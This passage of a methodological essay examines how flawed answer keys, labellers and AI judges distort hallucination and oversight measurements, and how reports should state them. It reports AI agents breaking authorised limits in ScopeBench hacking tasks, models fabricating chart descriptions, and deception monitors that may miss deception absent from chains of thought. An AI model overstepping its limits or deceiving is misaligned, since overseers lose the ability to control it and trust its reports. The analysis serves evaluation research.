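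Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors make most future changes to the answer key. Specialists would recheck the key once the changes exceed 5% of the labels, and until then hidden items would reveal any decline in quality. Hidden items can reveal only the kinds of error they contain, so it would be safer if specialists also rechecked a random sample of undisputed labels.

### How a labeller's errors reach the corrected rate

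Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how a human labeller's mistakes distort a checker's estimated sensitivity and specificity. They treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so the version here swaps their terms. Let *h* be the labeller's sensitivity and *k* the labeller's specificity. If the checker flags *x* false claims and *y* true ones in the calibration set, then:

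flagged and labelled false = *h* × *x* + (1 − *k*) × *y*

flagged and labelled true = (1 − *h*) × *x* + *k* × *y*

The four coefficients form the matrix that turns the true counts into the counts a tester sees. Suppose 200 of 1,000 calibration claims are false. The checker has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 160 false claims and 40 true ones. The labeller catches 70% of false claims, near the upper end of the range for the DeepFact specialists, and passes 95% of true ones.

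| | Labelled false | Labelled true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 114 | 86 | 200 |
| Passed | 66 | 734 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

A tester who trusts these labels will estimate a sensitivity of 63% (114/180) and a specificity of 90% (734/820). Putting those figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the following results for three other models:

| True rate | Apparent rate | Corrected rate |
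|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | −3.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 46.4% |

The correction makes the estimate worse in all three cases. For the most truthful model, the tester would report a hallucination rate of zero.

A better checker wouldn't help. When the labeller and the checker err independently, the algebra reduces to:

corrected rate = (true rate − *m*) / (*v* − *m*)

Here *v* is the share of claims labelled false that really are false (140 of 180, or 78%), and *m* is the share of claims labelled true that are actually false (60 of 820, or 7%). The formula no longer includes the checker's accuracy, so a perfect checker calibrated on these labels would also give −3.3% for the model with a true rate of 5%.

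The tester can correct for the labeller's errors if their rates are known, for instance from claims that a panel of experts has settled. In the example, the equations are 114 = 0.70*x* + 0.05*y* and 86 = 0.30*x* + 0.95*y*, which give *x* = 160 and *y* = 40. The Rogan-Gladen formula, applied to the labeller, corrects the labelled rate of 18% to the true 20%, and the checker's real sensitivity and specificity can then be calculated. Choi and colleagues point out that this correction adds uncertainty. Correcting a rate from human labels multiplies its variance by about 1 divided by the square of the labeller's Youden index, or 2.4 here, and there is further uncertainty because the labeller's error rates are also estimates. If those rates are unknown and each claim has only one label, the true rate can't be recovered without further assumptions.

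The solution also requires the labeller's and checker's errors to be independent, given whether a claim is true. In the example, the labeller misses 60 false claims and the checker misses 40, so independence implies that 12 claims are missed by both. If 25 are missed by both instead, the same equations give the checker a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97.5%. A model whose claims are false 5% of the time would then get a corrected rate of 7.1%. If the labeller misses all 40 claims that the checker misses, the estimated sensitivity is 102%, which is impossible, so the problem is at least detectable.

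People and AI models tend to fail on the same items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, plans for unsafe actions and conversations with a deceptive AI. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of the items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap arises because a few of the eight datasets are harder than the rest. Errors were more strongly correlated between two AI models (0.60) than between a person and a model (0.41).

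AI assistance seems to increase the overlap. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%). But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and a gain on the items it got right offset the loss. People were not randomly assigned to conditions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on items where a model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

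In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested an AI fact-checking assistant at Google DeepMind. People relied on it too much when they saw its labels, explanations and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. This supports the earlier advice to show reviewers the evidence without the verdict.

### A monitor for deception

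The same arithmetic applies to oversight evaluations, which test how well people or automated monitors detect an AI's errors or misconduct. In its safety report for GPT-5, OpenAI describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and flags responses that misrepresent that reasoning or the model's actions. On conversations typical of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older o3 model and 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model.

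OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated its recall (sensitivity) at 84% and its precision (positive predictive value) at 81%. OpenAI does not report specificity, but the published figures still limit what the true rates could be.

Suppose the monitor also catches 84% of deceptive responses in real use. Let *p* be the true rate of deception and *f* the share of honest responses that the monitor wrongly flags. For GPT-5:

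0.021 = 0.84 × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If there are no false alarms, *p* is 0.021 / 0.84, or 2.5%. If every flag is a false alarm, *p* is zero and *f* is 2.1%. Any true rate from 0% to 2.5% therefore fits the data.

For o3, the same equation gives *p* = (0.048 − *f*) / (0.84 − *f*). If the monitor has the same false-alarm rate on both models, *f* can't exceed 2.1%, because a higher rate would have produced more flags on GPT-5 than it actually had. o3's true rate would then be between 3.3% and 5.7%.

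| False-alarm rate | GPT-5 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 3.2 points |
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 3.3 points |
| 2.1% | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3 points |

As with corrected rates in general, the difference between the two models' deception rates is much more certain than either rate. The ratio is very uncertain, because GPT-5 could be deceptive anywhere from never to a little less than half as often as o3.

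The precision figure can't narrow the range on its own, because precision depends on how many of the test conversations were deceptive. If half were, the published recall and precision imply that the monitor flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Its false-alarm rate in real use must be much lower, since it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5 responses there. The false-alarm rates in testing and real use could match only if deceptive conversations made up less than about 10% of the test set. If they made up more, the honest conversations in the test set must have been easier to mistake for deception than those in real use.

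The deceptive conversations may have been unusual too, in which case the recall figure wouldn't apply to other conversations. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure when a task was impossible or a tool was broken, so its remaining deception may be of other kinds that are harder to spot. If there were no false alarms and the monitor caught only 37% of GPT-5's deceptive responses but still 84% of o3's, the two models would be equally deceptive. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided which test conversations were deceptive. If people decided by reading the same chains of thought, both they and the monitor would have missed any deception that didn't show up there.

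### Firmer sources of truth

Some tests avoid the problem of an AI knowing more than its checkers because the test design determines the correct answer. OpenAI gave o3 and GPT-5 questions about scientific charts after removing the charts, so any description of a chart had to be made up. It classified 87% of o3's responses and 9% of GPT-5's as deceptive.

Planted errors work the same way, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or subtly defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the subtle defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. A researcher who had to find the defects the same way might have missed them too.

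Planted errors measure sensitivity only to errors of the same kind, and they don't show how often a model makes natural ones. The planted errors can also be faulty. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) tests AI judges by altering images and checking whether their verdicts change. People inspected 50 alterations from each of two image sets and found them all valid, but up to about 7% of the alterations in each set could still be faulty. A judge that uses the image may also fail to react because it can't perceive the change, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

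Testers can ask the AI about events that haven't happened yet and check its answers later. The AI can't have copied the answer from a faulty website, and the tester doesn't need to know more than the AI. Huang and colleagues mention a related test, RealTime QA, which regularly adds questions about recent events. The drawbacks are that testers have to wait for results and that few kinds of questions are suitable. Forecasts also have to be scored differently, because a forecast of a 70% chance isn't false just because the event doesn't happen. Testers have to collect many such forecasts and see whether about 70% of the events occur.

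Scientific claims are rarely settled so cleanly. One dataset labels as true the claim that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the study behind the label supports that claim. But newer research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, so the right label depends on when the claim is judged and which cardiovascular conditions count.

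In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check every step of a proof, so people don't have to follow the argument, however long it is or however much better the AI is at mathematics. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone has defined "prime" in a way that includes 1, the program may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually much easier than checking the proof, but most claims in a chatbot's answer can't be stated formally.

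Consistency checks can detect false answers without an answer key. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 factual questions twice, in different words, and 80 pairs of answers contradict each other. Each of those pairs contains at least one false answer, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers (4%) are false. The true rate could be far higher, because the check misses any falsehood that the model gives both times. Shi and colleagues used agreement among a model's repeated answers to decide when to rely on a person instead of the model. On the deception tasks, this method missed many of the cases where the people were right and the model was wrong.

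### The keys behind oversight experiments

Experiments on overseeing stronger AI need questions whose answers are known to the researchers but not to the judges. Games are one way to arrange this. In Mafia, for example, players try to work out who has secretly been assigned the role of a criminal, which the organisers already know. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of Mafia and three other games, in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer.

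Another way is to hide a text from the judge. In some debate experiments, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question about a passage that only they can read. The passage settles the question, so the answer key is fairly reliable, but the debaters' only guaranteed advantage is having read it. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises earlier work in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

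In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose subjects that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

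This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return towards that level. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, and with groups of that size, the 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be luck.

The answer key is also uncertain, because no domain experts verified the statements. If 5% of the pairs had their labels swapped, and these errors were unrelated to the arguments, the measured gain would be 10% smaller than the real one. But Claude may share some of the researchers' misconceptions and argue for them more convincingly. If it then talked a judge out of a correct belief, that would count as a success for debate.

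*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had human judges assess claims about COVID-19 from the debaters' arguments, without seeing the underlying sources. The researchers treated each claim as factually true or false, although they had chosen claims with varying levels of scientific consensus. Such an answer key is probably sound where the evidence is overwhelming, but it is least certain for the contested claims on which people most need help.

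Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate, which may still leave too many errors for their purpose. Their case for combining people with AI depends on the 12.7% of items where the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, the errors would account for only a point or two of that figure, but errors concentrated on questions Sonnet had answered correctly could account for most of it. Some concentration is likely because the researchers also required a screening model to score below 70% on each dataset, and faulty labels lower a model's score. For 800 of the items, the answer key records which of two responses the original participants preferred, so a "right" answer on those items is one that matches a participant's preference.

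Some answer keys come partly from an AI. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) scores the quality of code in 54 directories. People graded only 15 of them, and a model tuned to match the human scores graded the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of its results on code therefore measure agreement with a model, the practice it argues against. If the researchers had called all 54 scores expert labels, readers could not have known that a model produced most of them.

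Even when the answer key is sound, the scoring program can create a false result. In one dataset used by Shi and colleagues, each question required four true-or-false judgements. Their program originally accepted only one format and silently discarded answers such as "1. TRUE". This removed 25.8% of the answers from people working alone, but only 0.08% of those from people whose AI assistant had split the task into steps, because the assistant's interface restricted how they could reply. The discarded answers accounted for most of the assistant's apparent benefit on that dataset. The researchers later found the fault and recovered them.

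## What should a report of factuality or oversight results state?

Readers can allow for a flawed answer key or an inaccurate checker only if the testers publish enough detail about both. Medical journals have had a checklist for reporting such details since 2003, but many authors still leave out basic facts about the reference standard. AI developers often leave out the same facts about their answer keys. Researchers also disagree about whether to publish raw rates or corrected ones.

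### What medical journals ask for

*STARD 2015* (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy; Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should report. Most of the list applies to AI if the checker is treated as the new test and the human labels as the reference standard.

Authors should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, and explain why they chose it over any alternatives. They should also state its cut-off for a positive result and whether they set it in advance. In a factuality test, the cut-off would include how far off a number can be before it counts as false.

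Another item is whether the people applying the reference standard could see the new test's results. The guide to the checklist, *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016), explains that this item requires authors to say what the assessors knew, not to blind them, so that readers can judge the risk of incorporation bias.

STARD also calls for a diagram showing how many patients reached each stage of the study. Cohen and colleagues report that up to 26% of diagnostic studies do not check every patient against the reference standard. In other studies, patients with a positive scan have a biopsy, while those with a negative scan only have follow-up appointments. The AI equivalent would be an expert reading the original sources for flagged claims but only doing a quick web search for the rest.

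A report should also state how it treated claims that reviewers couldn't settle, and ideally give the best and worst cases. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 claims, find 50 false and can't decide about 60. The hallucination rate is 5.3% if they drop the 60, 5.0% if they count them as true and 11% if they count them as false.

Authors should publish the two-by-two table of test results against reference results, with intervals for the accuracy figures. The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when the comparison method isn't good enough to count as a reference standard. The arithmetic is the same, but these names don't imply that the comparison method is right.

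A 2017 extension, STARD-BLCM, adapts the list for latent class models, which have no reference standard to describe. Authors must state the model's assumptions instead, so readers can judge them. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, follows the extension. It assumes that the three tests err independently because they detect different things. But two of them detect antibodies, so both could miss a patient who hasn't produced any yet.

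Authors also have to define the hidden class. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, on a bacterial infection in Indian cattle and buffaloes, counts an animal as infected if it has ever been infected long enough to produce a detectable immune response. Two of the three tests detect the bacterium's DNA. If an animal has recovered, a DNA test that correctly finds no bacteria counts as having missed an infection. Someone who infers hallucinations from a panel of LLM judges should likewise say whether the hidden class is "false" or "not in the reference".

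The latest extension, STARD-AI (2025), adds or changes 18 items for studies in which the test is an AI system. These cover the data, the system, how the researchers evaluated it, and possible bias against particular groups.

### Whether checklists improve reporting

More than 300 journals endorse STARD, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. Reporting improved only slightly after the first version came out in 2003, with the average study reporting 1.4 more STARD items than before (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2).

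The journal *Radiology* went further in 2016 and made such checklists mandatory. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, compared 39 of its studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29, but the gains were very uneven:

| What the authors reported | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of the flow of patients | 38% | 96% |
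| How they selected patients | 56% | 93% |
| Reference standard in enough detail to repeat it | 62% | 63% |
| What the reference assessors knew | 26% | 37% |
| How they handled unclear results | 28% | 22% |
| How they handled missing results | 31% | 22% |
| Two-by-two table | 5% | 11% |

Nearly every study now includes the diagram, perhaps because an editor can see at a glance if it is missing. Reporting on the reference standard rose only from 26% to 37%, which could easily be chance with so few studies. Stahl and colleagues also found a higher average than in their earlier study of *European Radiology*, which endorses the checklist but doesn't require it. They suggest the requirement may explain the gap, though the two journals could differ in other ways.

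Medical studies of diagnostic accuracy have similar gaps in reporting. *Diagnostic accuracy research in glaucoma is still incompletely reported* found that 106 studies reported an average of 16.8 out of 31 checklist items. The rationale for the reference standard was among the poorly reported items. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 out of 30 items, and only five mentioned following STARD.

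Studies that use latent class models seem to do better. Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, found that 25 of them met 81% of the applicable STARD-BLCM items. That doesn't show that STARD-BLCM improved reporting, since 11 of the 25 came out before it. Some of the omissions were serious. Only three studies explained their sample size, and seven never tested whether their starting assumptions about the tests' accuracy had affected the results.

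A checklist therefore seems most likely to work when someone enforces it, but even then authors may skip the items that matter most when the answer key is imperfect.

### What AI developers publish

A single accuracy figure doesn't show what share of errors a grader catches. In OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, people agreed with the factuality grader on 75% of claims. Suppose they labelled 10 of every 100 claims false. The grader could have flagged all 10 and passed 65 of the other 90, or flagged none of the 10 and passed 75 of the 90. Agreement is 75% in both cases, so the grader could have caught anywhere from none to all of the errors that people found. Reporting agreement separately for claims labelled false and claims labelled true, as the FDA recommends, would have shown what share it caught.

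Researchers at the security company Dreadnode published much more. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stay within the limits they are given. Eight models attempted 30 simulated hacking tasks, each presented as an authorised security test. In one task, the agent had to look for a secret code in a company's helpdesk system without changing who owned any support ticket. The researchers designed each task so that the agent could get the code only by breaking the rules.

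An agent that handed in the code had therefore certainly broken them, and this happened in 227 of 1,440 attempts. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 read the other 1,213 and flagged 331. To measure the judge's accuracy, an expert labelled 50 flagged attempts and 50 passed ones without seeing the verdicts. The expert upheld 36 of the flags and found no violations among the passed attempts. The table compares what the developers published about this judge and two of OpenAI's checkers:

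| | GPT-5 factuality grader | GPT-5 deception monitor | ScopeBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Claim | Response | Attempt at a task |
| Accuracy | 75% agreement with people | Sensitivity 84%, positive predictive value 81% | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 90.5% |
| Share of the test items that were bad | Not reported | Not reported | 36 of 100 |
| Who set the correct labels | People, with OpenAI inspecting disagreements | Not explained | One expert, blind to the verdicts |

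Because Caldwell and colleagues gave the counts, readers can check the result. The judge flagged 331 attempts. If 28% of those flags are wrong, there were about 93 false alarms among roughly 975 innocent attempts, which matches the published specificity of 90.5%. The reported sensitivity of 100% is less certain. A sample of 50 passed attempts contained no violations, but as many as 6% of all passed attempts could still contain one. In that case, the judge would have missed about 50 violations, and its sensitivity would be 82%.

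### Raw or corrected rates?

Lee and colleagues recommend always publishing the corrected rate, with an interval that covers sampling error in both the test set and the calibration set. They point out that different judges distort scores by different amounts and in different directions, so apparent progress may come from a change of judge. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false. A judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% would flag 7.1% of the claims, and one with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99% would flag 4.0%. A developer who switched from the first judge to the second would seem to have cut hallucinations by almost half. Correcting either figure would give 5%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity had been estimated accurately.

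*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of views on the image-sharing site Pinterest goes to content that breaks its rules. An LLM labels a random sample every day, and people check some of its labels. The Pinterest researchers prefer to monitor the LLM and normally report the uncorrected rate. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction only if the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or if the LLM's bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect.

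They object to constant correction because measuring a tiny false-alarm rate takes a great many labels. But ignoring that rate can be worse. If 0.1% of views break a rule, an LLM with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate will flag 0.19% of all views, and more than half of those flags will be wrong.

A weakness of the policy is that the team must know the false-alarm rate quite precisely to decide that it is small enough to ignore. If the measured rate is 1%, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.1% to be ignored. To be confident that it is, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 innocent items without finding a false alarm. If the measured rate is 0.1%, they would have to check about 30,000.

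Monitoring is better suited to tracking one rate over time. If the LLM's error rates stay the same, a rise in the measured rate reflects a real rise, even if the level is wrong. If the error rates change, the comparison can mislead. When the measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same items and send experts the flagged ones that most influence the estimate. This can expose false alarms but not violations the LLM missed, so if the LLM starts missing more violations, the content could appear to have improved. The random sample that people check every day protects better against this.

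Caldwell and colleagues take a third position. They lead with uncorrected figures and add corrected ones to show how much the judge's errors might matter. These are the shares of attempts that broke the rules for three of the eight models:

| Model | Proved by the code | Proved or flagged | Corrected, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.4% | 30.0% | 22.6% (9% to 37%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 61.9% (47% to 76%) |
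| Trinity Large Thinking | 4.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% (1% to 13%) |

The correction doesn't change the order of the eight models, but the result for Trinity shows why the corrected figures might not belong in the headline. The judge flagged 16 (9.3%) of the Trinity attempts that hadn't produced the code. Its estimated false-alarm rate across all eight models was 9.5%, so the correction treats all 16 flags as mistakes, though some may well be real violations.

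The correction also depends heavily on which calibration set the researchers use. On an earlier set of 100 attempts labelled by five people, the judge's specificity was only 65.4%. With that figure, the correction would have removed every violation the judge found for six of the eight models. Most of the false alarms in the earlier set were on attempts that the human labellers also disagreed about, so the low specificity may be due as much to unclear cases as to the judge.

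Leading with the corrected rate makes sense when readers care about the level itself, the human labels come from a random sample of the outputs under test, and the interval is narrow enough to be useful. If the labels are few or come from other models' outputs, it is safer to lead with the raw rate and show the corrected one beside it. A raw rate alone is adequate only for tracking changes, and only if people keep testing the checker. The choice matters less if the testers publish the underlying counts, because readers can then apply or undo the correction themselves.

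### A short list of items

Each item below exposes an error described in earlier sections.

| What to state | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The unit, the denominator and the treatment of "I don't know" | Comparing rates that measure different things |
| The criterion: factual correctness or reference faithfulness | Counting true additions as hallucinations |
| How the testers chose the prompts | Rates inflated by picking questions that models had failed |
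| The version, date and estimated error rate of the answer key | Marking right answers wrong |
| The checker's model version and full instructions | Mistaking a new judge or prompt for a better model |
| How many outputs people checked, how they selected them, and whether they saw the verdicts | Verification bias and incorporation bias |
| The two-by-two counts, with unsettled cases shown separately | High agreement that hides low sensitivity |
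| The human labellers' own error rate, for example on planted errors | Falsehoods that the labellers miss |
| The raw rate, and a corrected rate with an interval | Bias from the checker, and false precision |
| For comparisons, the checker's error rates on each model | Ranking models in the wrong order |

An invented example shows the difference that these items make. A developer might typically write:

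> Our model has a hallucination rate of just 5.0%, according to an automated grader that agrees with human reviewers 98% of the time.

With the list, the same result would read:

> We drew 1,000 prompts at random from a week of ordinary use. The model declined 40 of them and made 10,000 checkable claims in its other responses. Our grader (model and prompt versions in the appendix) searched the web on November 2 and flagged 500 claims, or 5.0%, as false. We did not count true details as errors when a source left them out. Two people checked a random 150 of the flagged claims and a random 600 of the 9,500 passed ones without seeing the verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. Of the flagged claims, 105 were false, 42 were true and 3 could not be settled. Of the passed claims, 6 were false, 588 were true and 6 could not be settled. After weighting for the unequal sampling, we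 estimate that 4.5% of the claims are false (95% interval 3.8% to 5.6%) if we count unsettled claims as true, or 5.5% if we count them as false. The interval covers only the uncertainty from reviewing a sample of these 10,000 claims. Counting unsettled claims as true, the grader caught about 79% of false claims and passed 98% of true ones. The reviewers found 45 of 50 errors we had planted, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

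The 98% agreement in the short version is accurate but uninformative, because a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reviewers about 96% of the time. The raw rate of 5.0% is close to the estimate only because about 150 false alarms and 95 misses partly cancel. The grader's sensitivity could be from roughly 60% to 90%, because its estimate depends on six false claims among the 600 passed ones.

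The fuller version takes more time. If each claim takes five minutes, two people who each check all 750 claims will need about 125 hours in total. A developer who can't spare that time can still publish most of the other items with almost no extra work.

### Versions and rescoring

Answer keys change as people find mistakes in them, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. Suppose 3% of a test's stored answers are wrong, and a model gives false answers to 5% of the questions. If none of its false answers match the wrong stored answers, its measured error rate is 7.9%. The maintainers then correct the key, and a new model with a true error rate of 4% has a measured error rate of 4%. Anyone who compares the two published figures will think the new model's error rate is about half the old one's, when it is only a fifth lower.

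Testers should keep every response, rescore all the models when the key changes, and publish the old and new scores with the key's version number. They should also say how they found the errors, since rechecking only the questions that their newest model got wrong can raise its score but never lower it. Maintainers who keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them can still publish how many of the key's answers changed and how much each model's score moved.

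Changing the judge can affect results just as much. Dobi and colleagues compared several LLMs with a single human reviewer on content that experts had already labelled. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 points below the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Gemini's false-alarm rate was also 6 points higher than Claude's. The test set may have contained unusually difficult cases, but if violations are rare, even a much smaller change in the false-alarm rate would obscure any real trend.

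The Pinterest team therefore stores each label with the versions of the model, prompt and policy that produced it. When a policy changes, the team periodically relabels old items so that earlier and later rates are comparable. It also tries to keep using the same version of the LLM, though providers sometimes update or withdraw models. A tester who expects to lose access to a judge can run the old and new judges on the same outputs while both are available, and publish the difference.

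Saved outputs also let other people check the results. Caldwell and colleagues released complete records of all 2,160 attempts, including 720 in which the agents had no limits to respect. Anyone who doubts the judge's verdicts can read the attempts or score them again with a better judge.
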